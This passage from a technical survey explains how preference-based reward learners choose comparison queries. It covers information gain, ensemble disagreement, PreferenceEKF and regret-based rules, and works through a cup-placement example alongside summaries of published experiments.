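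The query at 8 cm yields the full bit only if the person presses "about equal" for every tie. If people always recognise a failure but treat ties as the model does at δ = 1, they say "about equal" to fewer than half of the double successes, and the query yields only 0.53 bits.

### Tests in simulation

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in four simulated environments: a simple linear system, the driving task, the ball-tossing robot and a Fetch robot whose arm had to reach a target among obstacles. They drew 100 true weight vectors at random and simulated a person's answers for each. Both rules chose from the same pool of 500,000 random pairs. They measured learning by the average cosine between the sampled and true weights. Learning was faster with information gain in all four environments, with and without the "about equal" button.

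A fixed pool puts volume removal at a disadvantage because the search can't stop at a helpful local peak. But information gain still outperformed volume removal when Bıyık and colleagues repeated the test in three of the environments with trajectories synthesised by continuous search.

The simulated people also made fewer wrong choices under information gain than under volume removal, especially in the early queries. They made only slightly fewer wrong choices than under random selection. Random pairs often have a large margin, which makes them easy to answer, though the learner may already be able to predict the answer.

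The button reduced wrong answers further and sped up learning. To find out whether this was only because people no longer had to guess, Bıyık and colleagues reran the simulations and discarded the "about equal" answers. Learning slowed in the driving, tossing and Fetch tasks, so the answers were informative there. Discarding them made little difference in the linear system. In another test, each simulated person had a different δ between 0 and 2, and the learner had to infer it together with the weights. Knowing δ helped, but the button was still better than forced choice when δ had to be inferred.

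These simulated people all answered by the formula that the learner used to score its questions, apart from the unknown δ in the last test. That favours information gain, which uses the formula to estimate which questions are easy.

### Tests with people

The user study removes that advantage. Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing simulations, and twelve worked with a physical Fetch robot. In each task, participants answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, mixed in random order, without knowing which rule had chosen each question. They had no "about equal" button.

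After every question, participants rated how easy it was to choose on a seven-point scale, and they found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). The difference in indistinguishable pairs was significant for driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005) but not reported as significant for the Fetch robot. At the end of the driving and tossing tasks, participants watched one trajectory optimised for each of the two learned rewards. They preferred the one for the information-gain reward in both tasks (p < 0.05). The Fetch robot had no final comparison because optimising its trajectories took too much computing.

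The final comparison matters most, because easy questions help little if the learned reward is no better. It supports information gain over volume removal when each method learns from 15 answers, but it did not include a third trajectory learned from random questions. To encourage consistent answers, participants also ranked the features in plain language before they started, so they may have behaved more like the response model than people usually do.

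### Starting from a demonstration

In a 2020 extension, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues had the person demonstrate the task before answering questions. The learner treats a demonstration as a noisy sign of high reward. It multiplies its starting belief in each w by exp(β_D · w · φ(demonstration)), where β_D is how reliable the demonstration is, and then selects questions by information gain.

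They argue that demonstrations should come first, because the learner can adapt its questions to a demonstration but can't adapt a demonstration to earlier answers. This is certainly right for a single question, because the best question after the demonstration is at least as informative as one chosen without seeing it. Their proof extends the claim to whole sequences, but it requires the greedily chosen questions to provide at least as much information in total as any others, which greedy choice doesn't guarantee. In simulations with one demonstration and 15 questions, starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better. Leaving out the demonstration hurt performance much more, especially in the early questions. The simulated demonstration was the best trajectory in the pool, which few people steering a robot arm could match.

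Poor demonstrations can slow learning. In the simulated Fetch task, learning was slower when it started from three demonstrations than from one, probably because good demonstrations are hard to produce there and the extra ones concentrated the belief around the wrong goal. That experiment used volume removal to choose questions, as did a user study in which 15 people preferred one demonstration plus 15 questions to five demonstrations alone. Both support combining demonstrations with questions, but neither tests information gain. The 2020 paper also includes the earlier comparison between the two selection rules, so it doesn't count as a second confirmation.

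Bıyık and colleagues mention one drawback of easy questions: later research found that they can make people think the robot hasn't learned something when it has.

### Does the greedy guarantee hold?

Information gain is a greedy rule too, and the 2019 paper claimed a guarantee for it like the one for volume removal, with information in place of volume. The proof needs several premises, which hold to different degrees:

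- The queries come from a finite set. This is true of a fixed pool but not of trajectories synthesised by continuous search.
- The learner computes the score exactly. In the experiments it used 100 sampled weight vectors, so this holds only approximately.
- More answers never reduce the expected information. This is always true.
- Information has diminishing returns over fixed sets of queries, a property called submodularity. It holds if each answer depends only on the weights and the pair shown, and not on errors in earlier answers.

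The proof relies on a theorem about learners that pick all their questions in advance. A learner that chooses questions based on earlier answers needs a stronger property, adaptive submodularity, which the guarantee for volume removal also used. This property requires that a question's expected value never rise after any particular answer, but expected information gain can rise.

The cup example with a reliable "about equal" button shows how. At the start, a query at 15 cm is worth 0.34 bits, because the outer cup very probably fails. Suppose the learner asks about 14 cm first. With probability ⅞ the person picks the central cup, so θ must be below 14 cm and the query at 15 cm would provide no information. With probability ⅛ the person says "about equal", so θ lies between 14 and 16 cm and the query at 15 cm is worth 1 bit. The query's average value falls to 0.125 bits, as submodularity requires,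 but its value roughly triples if the person says "about equal".

The 2020 paper therefore withdraws the guarantee and describes information gain as submodular but not adaptive submodular. The rule may still perform well without the proof. In this same example, the answers are noise-free, so information gain picks the same queries as volume removal, which does have a guarantee.

*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) shows that greedy rules can nevertheless fail badly. Its example, adapted to this setting, might have 1,024 possible goals and a person who may have confused the two answer buttons for the whole session. A practice question with a known answer reveals whether the buttons are swapped. Ten other questions each reveal one binary digit of the goal's number, but the digit is reversed if the buttons are swapped. The learner can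 also ask about one goal at a time, and swapping doesn't affect those answers.

The best strategy takes 11 questions, while a greedy rule that scores each question only by its information about the goal takes more than 500 on average. The practice question gives no information about the goal, so it scores 0. Each digit question also scores 0, because its answer is as likely to be reversed as not. The practice and digit questions are useful only in combination. The greedy rule looks only one question ahead, so it misses their combined value and checks the goals one by one.

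This failure cannot occur in the standard setting, where errors in different answers are independent once the weights are known, so two answers together never provide more information than the sum of their separate gains. It can occur when answers share some other unknown, such as a person's δ. In their test with unknown δ, Bıyık and colleagues scored information about δ and the weights together, mainly to save computing. This also protects against the failure, since the practice question in the example with swapped buttons would score a full bit.

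Expected information gain can waste tests on distinctions that don't matter to the task. Golovin and colleagues describe a learner that only needs to know whether one particular hypothesis is true. Each available test checks a single hypothesis, so one test would be enough, but all the tests score the same. With 1,000 hypotheses, the greedy rule needs about 500 tests on average. A reward learner faces a milder version of this problem whenever different weights lead to the same behaviour, because telling those weights apart still counts as information gain.

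Their simulations are more encouraging. Simulated people chose between pairs of lotteries with logistic noise, and the learner tried to identify which of four economic theories described them. Information gain identified the theory significantly better than random questions did. Predictive entropy and generalised binary search, a close relative of volume removal, did significantly worse than random. Golovin and colleagues' own rule beat information gain when the theories' parameters were fixed, but not when the parameters were uncertain. Telling four theories apart is easier than learning a reward, but the answers were the same kind of noisy pairwise choices.

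### When the response model is wrong

Bıyık and colleagues say the main limitation of their approach is that it depends on a model of the person. If that model overestimates people's reliability, near-ties look informative. For the query with predicted margins of +0.2 and −0.2, the expected information gain is 0.007 bits if the learner assumes β = 1, but 0.47 bits if it assumes β = 10. As β grows further, the second term disappears for everything except exact ties, and the rule increasingly selects the hard questions it was meant to avoid. The learner can reduce this risk by estimating β from the answers, as it did with δ, but that only helps if the formula for people's answers has the right form.

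The cup example shows what happens if it doesn't. Suppose the person prefers the more central cup even when both succeed, and so picks it at every distance. The answers then carry no information about θ, but the learner still calculates an expected gain of 0.311 bits from a query at 8 cm. Each answer to that query doubles the learner's odds that θ is below 8 cm. After five answers, it puts the probability of this at 97%, even if θ is really 12 cm. With an "about equal" button that the learner treats as perfectly reliable, one answer is enough to rule out the true θ permanently.

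## Choosing pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees

To compute information gain, the learner has to sample reward functions from its belief, which is much harder for a neural reward than for a linear one. The reward network that Christiano and colleagues used for simulated robots has only two layers of 64 units, but that still means about 5,600 parameters when there are 20 inputs. Even a Gaussian approximation to the belief would need a covariance matrix with 31 million entries. The true belief is also far from Gaussian, because many different parameter settings fit the same answers. It has many separate peaks, and a random walk that starts on one may never reach another.

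An ensemble replaces the belief with several networks, each trained separately from different random starting parameters, so they reach different solutions. They all roughly fit the answers so far, but their predictions can differ wherever those answers don't determine the reward. The selection rule picks the pairs on which the predictions differ most.

### Three networks and ten times too many pairs

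Christiano and colleagues brought this rule to neural rewards in 2017. Their procedure repeats five steps:

1. The learner trains three reward networks. Each gets its own resampled copy of the data, with as many answers as the original, drawn at random with replacement. A copy leaves out about 37% of the answers and repeats others, so no two networks learn from quite the same evidence.
2. It draws ten times as many pairs of segments as it will show.
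3. Each network predicts, for every pair, which segment the person will prefer.
4. The learner shows the person the tenth of the pairs on which the three predictions have the highest variance.
5. It adds the answers to the data. The reward that trains the policy is the average of the three networks, after rescaling each to the same spread.

If p_m is the probability that model m gives to the person picking A, and p̄ is the average over all M models, then

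disagreement = (1/M) Σ_m (p_m − p̄)²

The answers don't have to be resampled for each network in the ensemble. In *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) train three networks on the same answers and vary only the starting parameters and the order of the data. They also add the networks' disagreement to the reward as a bonus, so that the robot seeks out behaviour on which the networks differ. This changes which trajectories are available to compare, which a selection rule cannot do. With 10,000 answers on a task of sweeping an object into a hole, the bonus raised the average success rate from 80% to 100%, but the improvement is uncertain because there were only five runs and the results without the bonus varied widely.

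### Disagreement and predictive entropy on the cup

Suppose a very large ensemble represents the starting belief about the cup, with each member assuming its own θ between 0 and 16 cm. For a query with the outer cup at x, a share x/16 of the members expect that cup to fail and give the central cup a probability of 1. The others expect a tie and give it ½. The variance is therefore

disagreement = ¼ · (x/16) · (1 − x/16)

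| Distance x of the outer cup | Predictive entropy | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 1 bit | 0 | 0 bits |
| 4 cm | 0.954 bits | 0.0469 | 0.204 bits |
| 8 cm | 0.811 bits | 0.0625 | 0.311 bits |
| 12 cm | 0.544 bits | 0.0469 | 0.294 bits |
| 16 cm | 0 bits | 0 | 0 bits |

Like information gain, disagreement is zero at 0 cm because every member predicts a tie, even though predictive entropy is highest there. Disagreement peaks at 8 cm, where the members split evenly.

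The two rules still rank some pairs differently. Disagreement scores 4 cm and 12 cm equally, while information gain scores 12 cm higher, because the same variance gives more information when the predictions are close to certain. For example, predictions of 50% and 70% from two members have a variance of 0.01, as do predictions of 79% and 99%, but the information gain is 0.030 bits in the first case and 0.089 bits in the second.

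It also matters that the members predict probabilities instead of just voting. If two members predict margins of +0.2 and −0.2, the variance of their probabilities is 0.0025, compared with 0.20 for margins of +3 and −3. If each member only votes for A or B, the variance is 0.25 in both cases, so a pair that both members consider nearly tied looks as useful as one on which they strongly disagree.

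Real ensembles are also much smaller than this one. With three members, any cup query scores 0 if all three agree and 0.056 if one differs from the other two. Members with thresholds of 3, 7 and 12 cm would therefore give the same score to every query between 3 and 12 cm. A small ensemble can also miss plausible values of θ. The belief gives a 25% chance that θ is at least 12 cm, but 42% of ensembles of three random members would contain no such member. All three would then agree that a cup at 12 cm fails, so the rule would give that query a score of 0.

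### The first comparison with random queries

Christiano and colleagues tested their selection rule by removing it. One variant kept the ensemble but picked queries at random, and another also replaced the ensemble with a single network. Each variant learned from 700 synthetic answers on the simulated robot tasks and 5,500 on the Atari games. They compared the variants by the true reward that the resulting policies earned, averaged over five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari.

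The results were mixed. Christiano and colleagues call the rule a crude approximation and say that "in some tasks it actually impairs performance". Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, count an improvement in about three quarters of the tasks. Each task had three to five runs, so some of the differences in either direction may be due to chance.

The test also favored the rule in one respect. The simulated person always preferred the segment with the higher true reward and called exact ties equal, so its answers were reliable even for near-ties, where people's would not be. But the test measured the policy's reward at the end of a long and unstable training process, so it could have failed to detect a more accurate reward model.

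### When all the members are wrong together

An ensemble can only reveal errors on which its members differ. Suppose the person has a reliable "about equal" button and has judged a cup at 2 cm equal to the central one and a cup at 14 cm worse. An exact belief would spread θ evenly between 2 and 14 cm. Three networks with the same architecture might all fit similar smooth curves between the two points, with the drop near the middle, at 7.5, 8 and 8.5 cm. All three would then predict that a cup at 11 cm fails, although it has a 25% chance of success under the exact belief.

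In this small example, the error is corrected because the rule selects a query about 8 cm, the person answers "about equal", and the networks' predictions have to change to fit that answer. Correction is less likely when all the members miss the same thing, such as a feature that none of them represents, and their disagreement never leads the rule to select a query that tests it.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, make this precise for models that predict the next piece of text. They define a model's avoidable error as how much worse it predicts than a perfect predictor could. The members' average avoidable error has two parts:

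average error of the members = error removed by pooling their predictions + error that remains

The first part measures how much the members disagree. The second includes every error they share, and no measure of disagreement can detect it.

Ensemble members disagree much less when they share more of their training. In the experiments by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, models that split from a common parent halfway through training disagreed about 63% less than fully independent ones. Extrapolating to a split with a tenth of training left gives a reduction of 82%. Training only small add-on matrices, known as LoRA adapters, reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four compared with updating every parameter from the same parent. Penalizing agreement increased the differences between models, but mostly by making the individual models worse.

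These measurements come from language models, not reward models, so the percentages may not carry over. But the concern applies directly to reward models for text, which researchers usually build by fine-tuning one large pre-trained language model on people's answers.

### Ensembles of language reward models

Gleave and Irving ran into this problem. They took a language model with 417 million parameters and made several copies, each with a new random final layer, then fine-tuned each copy on a different half of the human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The learner could buy 4,096 answers. For each one, it drew 16 pairs at random and chose one of them by one of four rules:

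- Random selection.
- Uncertainty sampling, which for pairs amounts to choosing by predictive entropy.
- Thompson sampling, which picks one member at random and follows that member's predicted rewards.
- Disagreement, the variance of the members' predicted probabilities.

Over five runs, none of the other rules was significantly better than random selection. Gleave and Irving suggest that uncertainty sampling showed no clear gain because many pairs of summaries are hard for people to judge. Ensemble disagreement is supposed to avoid favoring pairs merely because they are hard to judge, so this explanation should not apply to it.

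To find out whether the rule or the ensemble was at fault, they trained a separate model on all the human answers and used its answers in place of a person's. Because they knew this model's true answer probabilities, they could measure the ensemble's error on each pair and compare it with how much the members disagreed. The rank correlation between error and disagreement was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. Resampling the data made no significant difference.

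Gleave and Irving suspected that the copies were too similar because they all came from one pre-trained model, but they didn't test this by training several language models from scratch. They also allow that random selection may be hard to beat on such a narrow task. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) provides part of the missing test by comparing reward models from the same pre-training run with reward models from different runs. When one model picked the best of several texts, other models from the same run overrated that text too. Two models from different runs disagreed on the best of 16 texts more than half the time. These results support Gleave and Irving's suspicion, but they don't show that a more varied ensemble would choose better queries.

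Ensembles commonly share one large model instead, because training several is expensive. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a typical design, in which a frozen language model turns each text into a list of numbers and several small networks, called heads, each turn that list into a reward. If the frozen model gives two outcomes the same list, every head must predict a tie between them. In the cup example, if a frozen image model produced the same list for 11 cm and 12 cm, adding more heads would not help the ensemble tell them apart.

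This design also measures the spread of the reward for each text, not of the predicted answer for a pair. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods, turns these spreads into bounds on the probability that a person picks text A over text B. The upper bound uses the highest plausible reward for A and the lowest for B, and the lower bound uses the reverse. If A and B are identical and each reward is uncertain by ±0.5, the bounds are 27% and 73%, even though every head predicts exactly 50%. A rule that picked the pairs with the widest bounds could choose ties again.

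### Good predictions with poor uncertainty

Researchers usually check a model's uncertainty by its calibration, meaning whether events it gives an 80% probability happen 80% of the time. To compute the expected calibration error, they sort predictions into bins by probability, find the gap in each bin between the average predicted probability and how often the predicted outcomes happened, and average the gaps. If a learner gives one trajectory in each of 100 pairs an 80% chance of being preferred, and people prefer that trajectory in 70 of the pairs, the error is 0.1.

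A low calibration error is not enough for choosing queries. If the order within each pair is random, a learner that predicts 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated even though it has learned nothing. The average predictions of Gleave and Irving's ensemble were well calibrated, matching how often people chose each summary, but the ensemble's disagreement was a poor guide to where it was wrong. Calibration of the average prediction tests the total uncertainty, but choosing queries requires an estimate of the part that comes from the learner's own lack of knowledge.

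*RewardUQ* therefore also tests the bounds. One measure penalises a lower bound that lies above the observed frequency or an upper bound that lies below it. Very wide bounds would easily avoid this penalty, so the comparison also counts how often the reward intervals of two texts don't overlap, and checks whether the model ranks the texts correctly in those cases. In these tests, the size of the language model and its starting point had the largest effect. *RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier work, which started from general-purpose language models, would have done better with a model already tuned for judging text.

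### Tracking the belief in 200 directions

Zhou and Biyik return to an explicit belief but keep it small. Their method, PreferenceEKF, assumes that a network can fit the answers by moving in only a few of its thousands of dimensions. It works as follows:

1. The person answers eight warm-up queries, and the learner trains one network on them. Along the way it records 200 parameter settings and extracts the main directions in which they differ. These directions span the subspace.
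2. The belief is a Gaussian over positions in this subspace. Its table of joint variation has 40,000 entries, not millions.
3. The learner draws 100 positions from the belief and converts each into a full network. It computes the information gain of the candidate queries from the predictions of these 100 networks.
4. The person answers the best query, and an extended Kalman filter updates the belief. The learner then returns to the third step.

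A Kalman filter tracks a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. Here the hidden quantity is the position in the subspace, and each answer is a measurement. The filter needs a measurement that changes linearly with the hidden quantity, so the extended version replaces the Bradley-Terry curve with its tangent at the current mean. For a single weight, the update is

K = variance × slope / (slope² × variance + noise)

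new mean = old mean + K × (answer − predicted probability)

new variance = old variance × (1 − K × slope)

where the answer is 1 for A and 0 for B. Suppose the weight has mean 0 and variance 1, and A has one unit more of the feature. The predicted probability is 50% and the slope of the curve there is 0.25. With the noise at 0.07, the value Zhou and Biyik use, K is 1.89. If the person picks A, the mean rises to 0.94 and the variance falls to 0.53.

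In this basic form, the variance falls by the same amount whichever answer the person gives. This suits a gradual preference better than a threshold, where one answer can be much more informative than the other, as with the cups at 0 and 8 cm. Zhou and Biyik reduce the problem by recomputing the tangent five times per answer, but the belief is still a Gaussian, which has only one peak.

### Label efficiency on simulated robots

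The experiments tested the method on twelve tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded robot behaviour that includes walking, twirling a pen and navigating a maze. After the warm-up, each learner made 60 queries from a pool of 150,000 pairs of segments. Simulated people answered according to the Bradley-Terry model and made mistakes in roughly 5 to 15% of cases.

PreferenceEKF had four competitors:

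- An ensemble of five networks.
- Dropout, which trains one network and produces varied predictions by switching off random units.
- A Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around one trained network.
- Last-layer sampling, which runs a random walk over the parameters of the final layer only.

The measure was the log-likelihood of 3,000 test answers, averaged over the course of learning and rescaled. All the methods in the table used information gain.

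| Method | Gain from choosing queries over random ones | Lead of PreferenceEKF when both choose |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 (p = 0.077) | – |
| Ensemble of five | 0.12 (p < 0.001) | 0.05 (p < 0.001) |
| Dropout | −0.02 (p = 0.825) | 0.25 (p < 0.001) |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 (p = 0.011) | 0.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 (p < 0.001) | 0.01 (p = 0.064) |

PreferenceEKF clearly beat three of the four competitors, mainly because it learned more from each answer. It did almost as well with random queries as with chosen ones, and the differences in the table imply that even with random queries it led the ensemble with chosen queries by about 0.04. The ensemble gained more than any other method from choosing its queries. This result is more favorable to ensembles than Gleave and Irving's, and it fits their explanation, since these five networks started from separate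 random parameters and not from one pre-trained model.

PreferenceEKF still led in a smaller test with three runs where each method used five networks, so the number of networks does not explain its lead either. The final scores correspond to PreferenceEKF typically assigning a probability of 80% to the answer actually given, compared with 60% for the ensemble and 46% for dropout, which is worse than guessing. An ensemble of 100 networks reached 73%.

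Zhou and Biyik also compared selection rules and found that information gain did best overall, followed by disagreement and then predictive entropy. With disagreement or predictive entropy, neither PreferenceEKF nor last-layer sampling did better than with random queries. Disagreement may have been at a disadvantage because they define it as the variance of the predicted label, not of its probability. If their program follows this definition, pairs that the models rate as nearly equal can get the top score.

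### Speed, calibration and harder data

PreferenceEKF took 12 minutes, the ensemble took about five times as long, and last-layer sampling took 13 hours. Much of the difference arises because the filter processes only the newest answer at each update, while the other methods retrain on all the answers so far. Zhou and Biyik acknowledge that this favours their method. When they cut the other methods' training to the same amount of computing, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace methods failed to learn properly.

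They measured calibration in detail on a single walking task with three runs. PreferenceEKF had the lowest expected calibration error. On the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual answer, the ensemble with chosen queries came first and PreferenceEKF second. This is modest evidence that PreferenceEKF estimates uncertainty better, and it again concerns total uncertainty.

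On three tasks from V-D4RL, a version of the benchmark with camera images, PreferenceEKF no longer beat the ensemble but matched it, and dropout did worse. The learner first adjusted a pre-trained image network on 150 answers, then froze it and tracked a belief about the small reward network on top. Choosing queries helped PreferenceEKF on average, but the benefit varied from task to task.

Another test used recordings of real robot arms moving objects, with each attempt marked as a success or a failure. PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling did best on the three tasks. Every query paired a success with a failure, so the pool contained none of the ties that make random selection inefficient, and the learner did not need to predict which pairs would have a clear answer.

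In the only test with human answers, which used crowd-sourced preferences for the D4RL tasks, no method predicted the answers well, and none did better with chosen queries than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to the answers coming from people with different preferences, which a belief about one reward function can't represent. That is plausible, but they didn't check it by fitting each person's answers separately.

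Finally, they trained policies on the learned rewards, using only the recorded behaviour. Although the reward models had differed clearly in how well they predicted answers, the policies performed about equally well, close to or slightly below policies trained on the true reward. This may be partly because, when the recordings show mostly expert behaviour, a policy can do well by imitating it and largely ignoring the reward.

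## Choosing pairs by their effect on behaviour

Volume removal, information gain and ensemble disagreement are all designed to learn an accurate reward function. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) argue that this goal can waste answers, because many parameter values may give the same reward and many rewards may give the same behaviour. For example, if two features always rise and fall together, only the sum of their weights matters. If two rewards have the same best trajectory, an answer that tells them apart doesn't change what the robot does.

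*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. A robot has four moves to collect food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know, and it can ask the person to rate each item. Only two routes could be best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the robot only needs ratings for the apple and the corn. To learn an accurate reward everywhere, it would have to ask about all four foods.

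### A poor cosine with no regret, and a good one with some

Suppose the robot arm can follow only two trajectories, A and B, with features for smoothness and clearance. A has features (8, 2) and B has (2, 7). Under the person's true weights of (0.6, 0.8), A is worth 6.4 and B is worth 6.8, so B is better.

| Learned weights | Angle from the true weights | Cosine | Trajectory chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
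| (0, 1) | 37° | 0.80 | B | 0 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 8° | 0.99 | A | 0.4 |

A and B earn equal reward when the weights are at an angle of 50°. The true weights are at 53° and the weights (0, 1) are at 90°, so B earns more under both. The weights that have a cosine of 0.99 with the true weights are at 45°. Using them leads to choosing A, which earns 6% less than the best reward under the true weights.

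A high cosine does limit the loss, though. Under the learned weights ŵ, the chosen trajectory is at least as good as the truly best one, and it follows that, for weights of length 1,

regret ≤ |w* − ŵ| × |φ(best) − φ(chosen)|

With a cosine of 0.99, the first factor is 0.14. The second is 7.8 here, so the regret can't exceed their product, 1.1. A large regret requires two trajectories with very different features.

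Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, examined both directions in the driving simulator. When the learned weights had a cosine of about 0.98 or more with the true weights, the car drove optimally in all their test scenarios, so near misses like the one in the table did no harm there. Wasted precision was more common. Across 3,000 random weight vectors, the distance from the true weights varied smoothly, but the quality of the resulting driving fell into a few distinct levels.

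### Maximum regret

Wilde and colleagues therefore select pairs by how much the robot could lose by confusing two candidates. Let ξ_A be the best trajectory under weights w_A, and ξ_B the best under w_B. They measure regret as a ratio of costs. Ellis and colleagues restate the score with differences in reward:

score = P(w_A) · P(w_B) · [ R_A(ξ_A) − R_A(ξ_B) + R_B(ξ_B) − R_B(ξ_A) ]

P is the current belief, and R_A and R_B are the rewards under the two candidates, w_A and w_B. The bracket adds the regret of following w_B when w_A is true to the regret of following w_A when w_B is true. In the two-trajectory example, this sum is 0.4 + 0.71 = 1.11 for the candidates (0.6, 0.8) and (0.71, 0.71). For (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) it is 0, because B is the better trajectory under both.

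For the driving tasks, the learner draws 200 weight vectors at the start and plans the best trajectory for each one. It then shows the person the pair of planned trajectories with the highest score, updates the belief and repeats. Its response model crudely assumes that the person picks the better trajectory 85% of the time, however small the difference.

Wilde and colleagues compared this rule with information gain on three simulated tasks, each with ten questions and 200 repetitions:

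- In the driving task with four features, information gain learned more accurate weights, but the two rules led to equally good driving.
- In a version with more features, information gain made little progress after the sixth question. By the eighth, at least three quarters of the runs with maximum regret were close to optimal.
- In the third task, a mobile robot had to cross a building with 18 areas that the user liked or disliked to varying degrees. With maximum regret, nearly all runs found the best path after five questions. With information gain, the average path still cost about 15% more than the best one, although the weights were equally inaccurate under both rules.

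The quick success in the building is less surprising given that the planner produced only 5 to 32 different paths, since five error-free answers can distinguish 32 possibilities. But information gain had the same paths to choose from, so their small number alone doesn't explain a difference between the two methods.

Maximum regret also produced easier questions. In the first driving task, simulated people picked the better trajectory 94% of the time under maximum regret and 84% under information gain. Two trajectories with a large regret between them usually differ clearly in reward, which makes them easier to compare, although the rule isn't designed to choose easy questions. Wilde and colleagues did not test the rule with real people.

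### When the success boundary affects the robot's choice

In the cup example, a robot that can reach the centre of the tray does not need the value of θ, so the regret is zero before the first question. Choosing pairs by information gain would still use answers to narrow θ down.

The boundary matters when the robot has a choice to make. Suppose a jug blocks the middle of the tray, so that the closest free spot is at 10 cm. The robot can put the cup there or hand it to the person, which is worth 0.5 because it takes their time. Under the starting belief, a cup at 10 cm has a 37.5% chance of success, so handing it over is the better choice, with an expected regret of 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.188.

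With the reliable "about equal" button, one question about a cup at distance x has these effects:

| Distance x of the outer cup | Information gain | Expected regret after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 0.811 bits | 0.188 |
| 8 cm | 1 bit | 0.063 |
| 10 cm | 0.954 bits | 0 |
| 12 cm | 0.811 bits | 0.063 |

Choosing by information gain selects the question at 8 cm. The question at 10 cm gives slightly less information about θ but determines what the robot should do. The question at 4 cm gives 0.811 bits of information but doesn't reduce the regret.

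Maximum regret reaches the same result without showing the central cup. It pairs a threshold above 10 cm with one below, and the person compares the two recommended behaviours, a cup at 10 cm and a cup handed over.

### Information about the difference between two policies

Maximum regret can only compare complete trajectories that are optimal for some candidate. The method of Lindner and colleagues separates what the learner wants to find out from what it shows the person, so it also works with short clips, single states and numerical ratings. For each question, it takes two steps:

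(π₁, π₂) = the pair of candidate policies that maximises H( G(π) − G(π′) )

query = the query that maximises I( G(π₁) − G(π₂) ; answer )

G(π) is the total reward that the learner expects policy π to earn, H is entropy and I is information gain. The learner first finds the two policies whose difference in value is most uncertain, then picks the query that gives the most information about that difference. In the food example, the cherry adds the same amount to both routes, so it cancels out of the difference and a question about it scores zero.

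Lindner and colleagues reject the more direct approach of maximising information about which policy is best, for two reasons. The learner would need a probability for every possible policy, which is usually infeasible. It might also use answers to distinguish between two policies that are almost equally good.

The learner obtains the candidate policies by drawing reward functions from its belief and training a policy on each. It can compute both steps exactly if the belief is a Gaussian process, a flexible model that gives a mean and variance for the reward in every state.

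The largest gains came in a task where a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The simulated expert rated clips instead of comparing them. After 20 ratings, a swimming robot's regret was 2.4 when the learner chose clips by their effect on behaviour, and 13.3 when it chose them by information gain about the reward. For a four-legged robot, the figures were 2.2 and 17.2. As the policy improved and the robot got further along the corridor, the first method asked about those further sections, while learners using the other rules kept asking about the whole corridor. The reward learned by the first method was not necessarily more accurate overall.

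With comparisons, the advantage was smaller, and in the driving task the method was only slightly better than information gain. Lindner and colleagues also built a neural-network version and tested it on eight standard robot tasks with 1,400 simulated comparisons. It learned good policies faster on average, but its results ranged from clearly best in one hopping task to worse than random selection in a running task. Some of this variation may come from the candidate pool, because the method also drew clips from its candidate policies, which the other rules didn't have.

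### Grouping rewards by what they are for

Finding the best policy is only one possible use of a reward. Someone might instead want to rank existing trajectories, or learn a reward in a simulator and use it on a real robot. Ellis and colleagues let the designer choose a function f(R, R′) that measures how well two rewards agree for the purpose at hand. The learner doesn't know the true reward, so it treats one random draw from its belief as the truth and tests another draw against it. It picks the query after which two such draws should agree best:

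score = E over answers [ E over w, w′ from the updated belief [ f(R_w, R_w′) ] ]

Computed literally, this would require new samples for every possible answer to every pair. Bayes' rule turns it into an expression that needs only samples from the current belief:

score = Σ_answers E[ P(answer | w) · P(answer | w′) · f(R_w, R_w′) ] / P(answer)

For the blocked tray, f could be 1 when two thresholds lead to the same action and 0 otherwise. At the start, two random thresholds lead to the same action with probability 53%. A question at 8 cm raises this to 81% on average, and a question at 10 cm raises it to 100%, so the rule selects 10 cm.

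The experiments use three versions of f. The first measures how well each reward predicts the answers that the other implies. The second is EPIC, a published distance between rewards that ignores differences with no effect on the best policy. The third turns each reward's scores for a list of trajectories into probabilities of choosing each one, then compares the two sets. Information gain is also a special case if f can depend on the belief.

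Ellis and colleagues tested the rule on transfer, where the learner asks questions in one setting and uses the reward in another:

- In an artificial problem with 15 features, 10 of the features had a different distribution in the new setting.
- In a simulation of a robot feeding a patient, the learner asked about one make of robot arm and applied the reward to another. The reward was the negative distance from the spoon to an unknown target.
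- In a text problem, it asked about comments from a Reddit forum on veterinary questions and applied the reward to a philosophy forum. The "people" were random weightings of 11 text features, such as readability and sentiment.

The new rule beat information gain in all three problems, by up to 85%. Matching f to the final measure usually gave the best result, though in the text problem the version based on predicted answers also did best on the measure that compares choice probabilities.

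These results don't isolate the benefit of grouping equivalent rewards. The new rule used examples from the setting where the reward would be applied, which information gain did not have, and this may explain much of the advantage. The three measures of success were also the functions that the rule maximised, and none of them measured the regret of a trained policy.

### Questions about what the robot no longer does

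When a robot learns by trial and error, its behaviour changes while people are still answering questions. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that pairs chosen to improve the reward model often show behaviour that the current policy rarely produces. In their demonstration, an agent had to cross a square to a goal and could use eight answers. Both random selection and ensemble disagreement drew segments from the agent's whole history, and many of these lay far from its current route.

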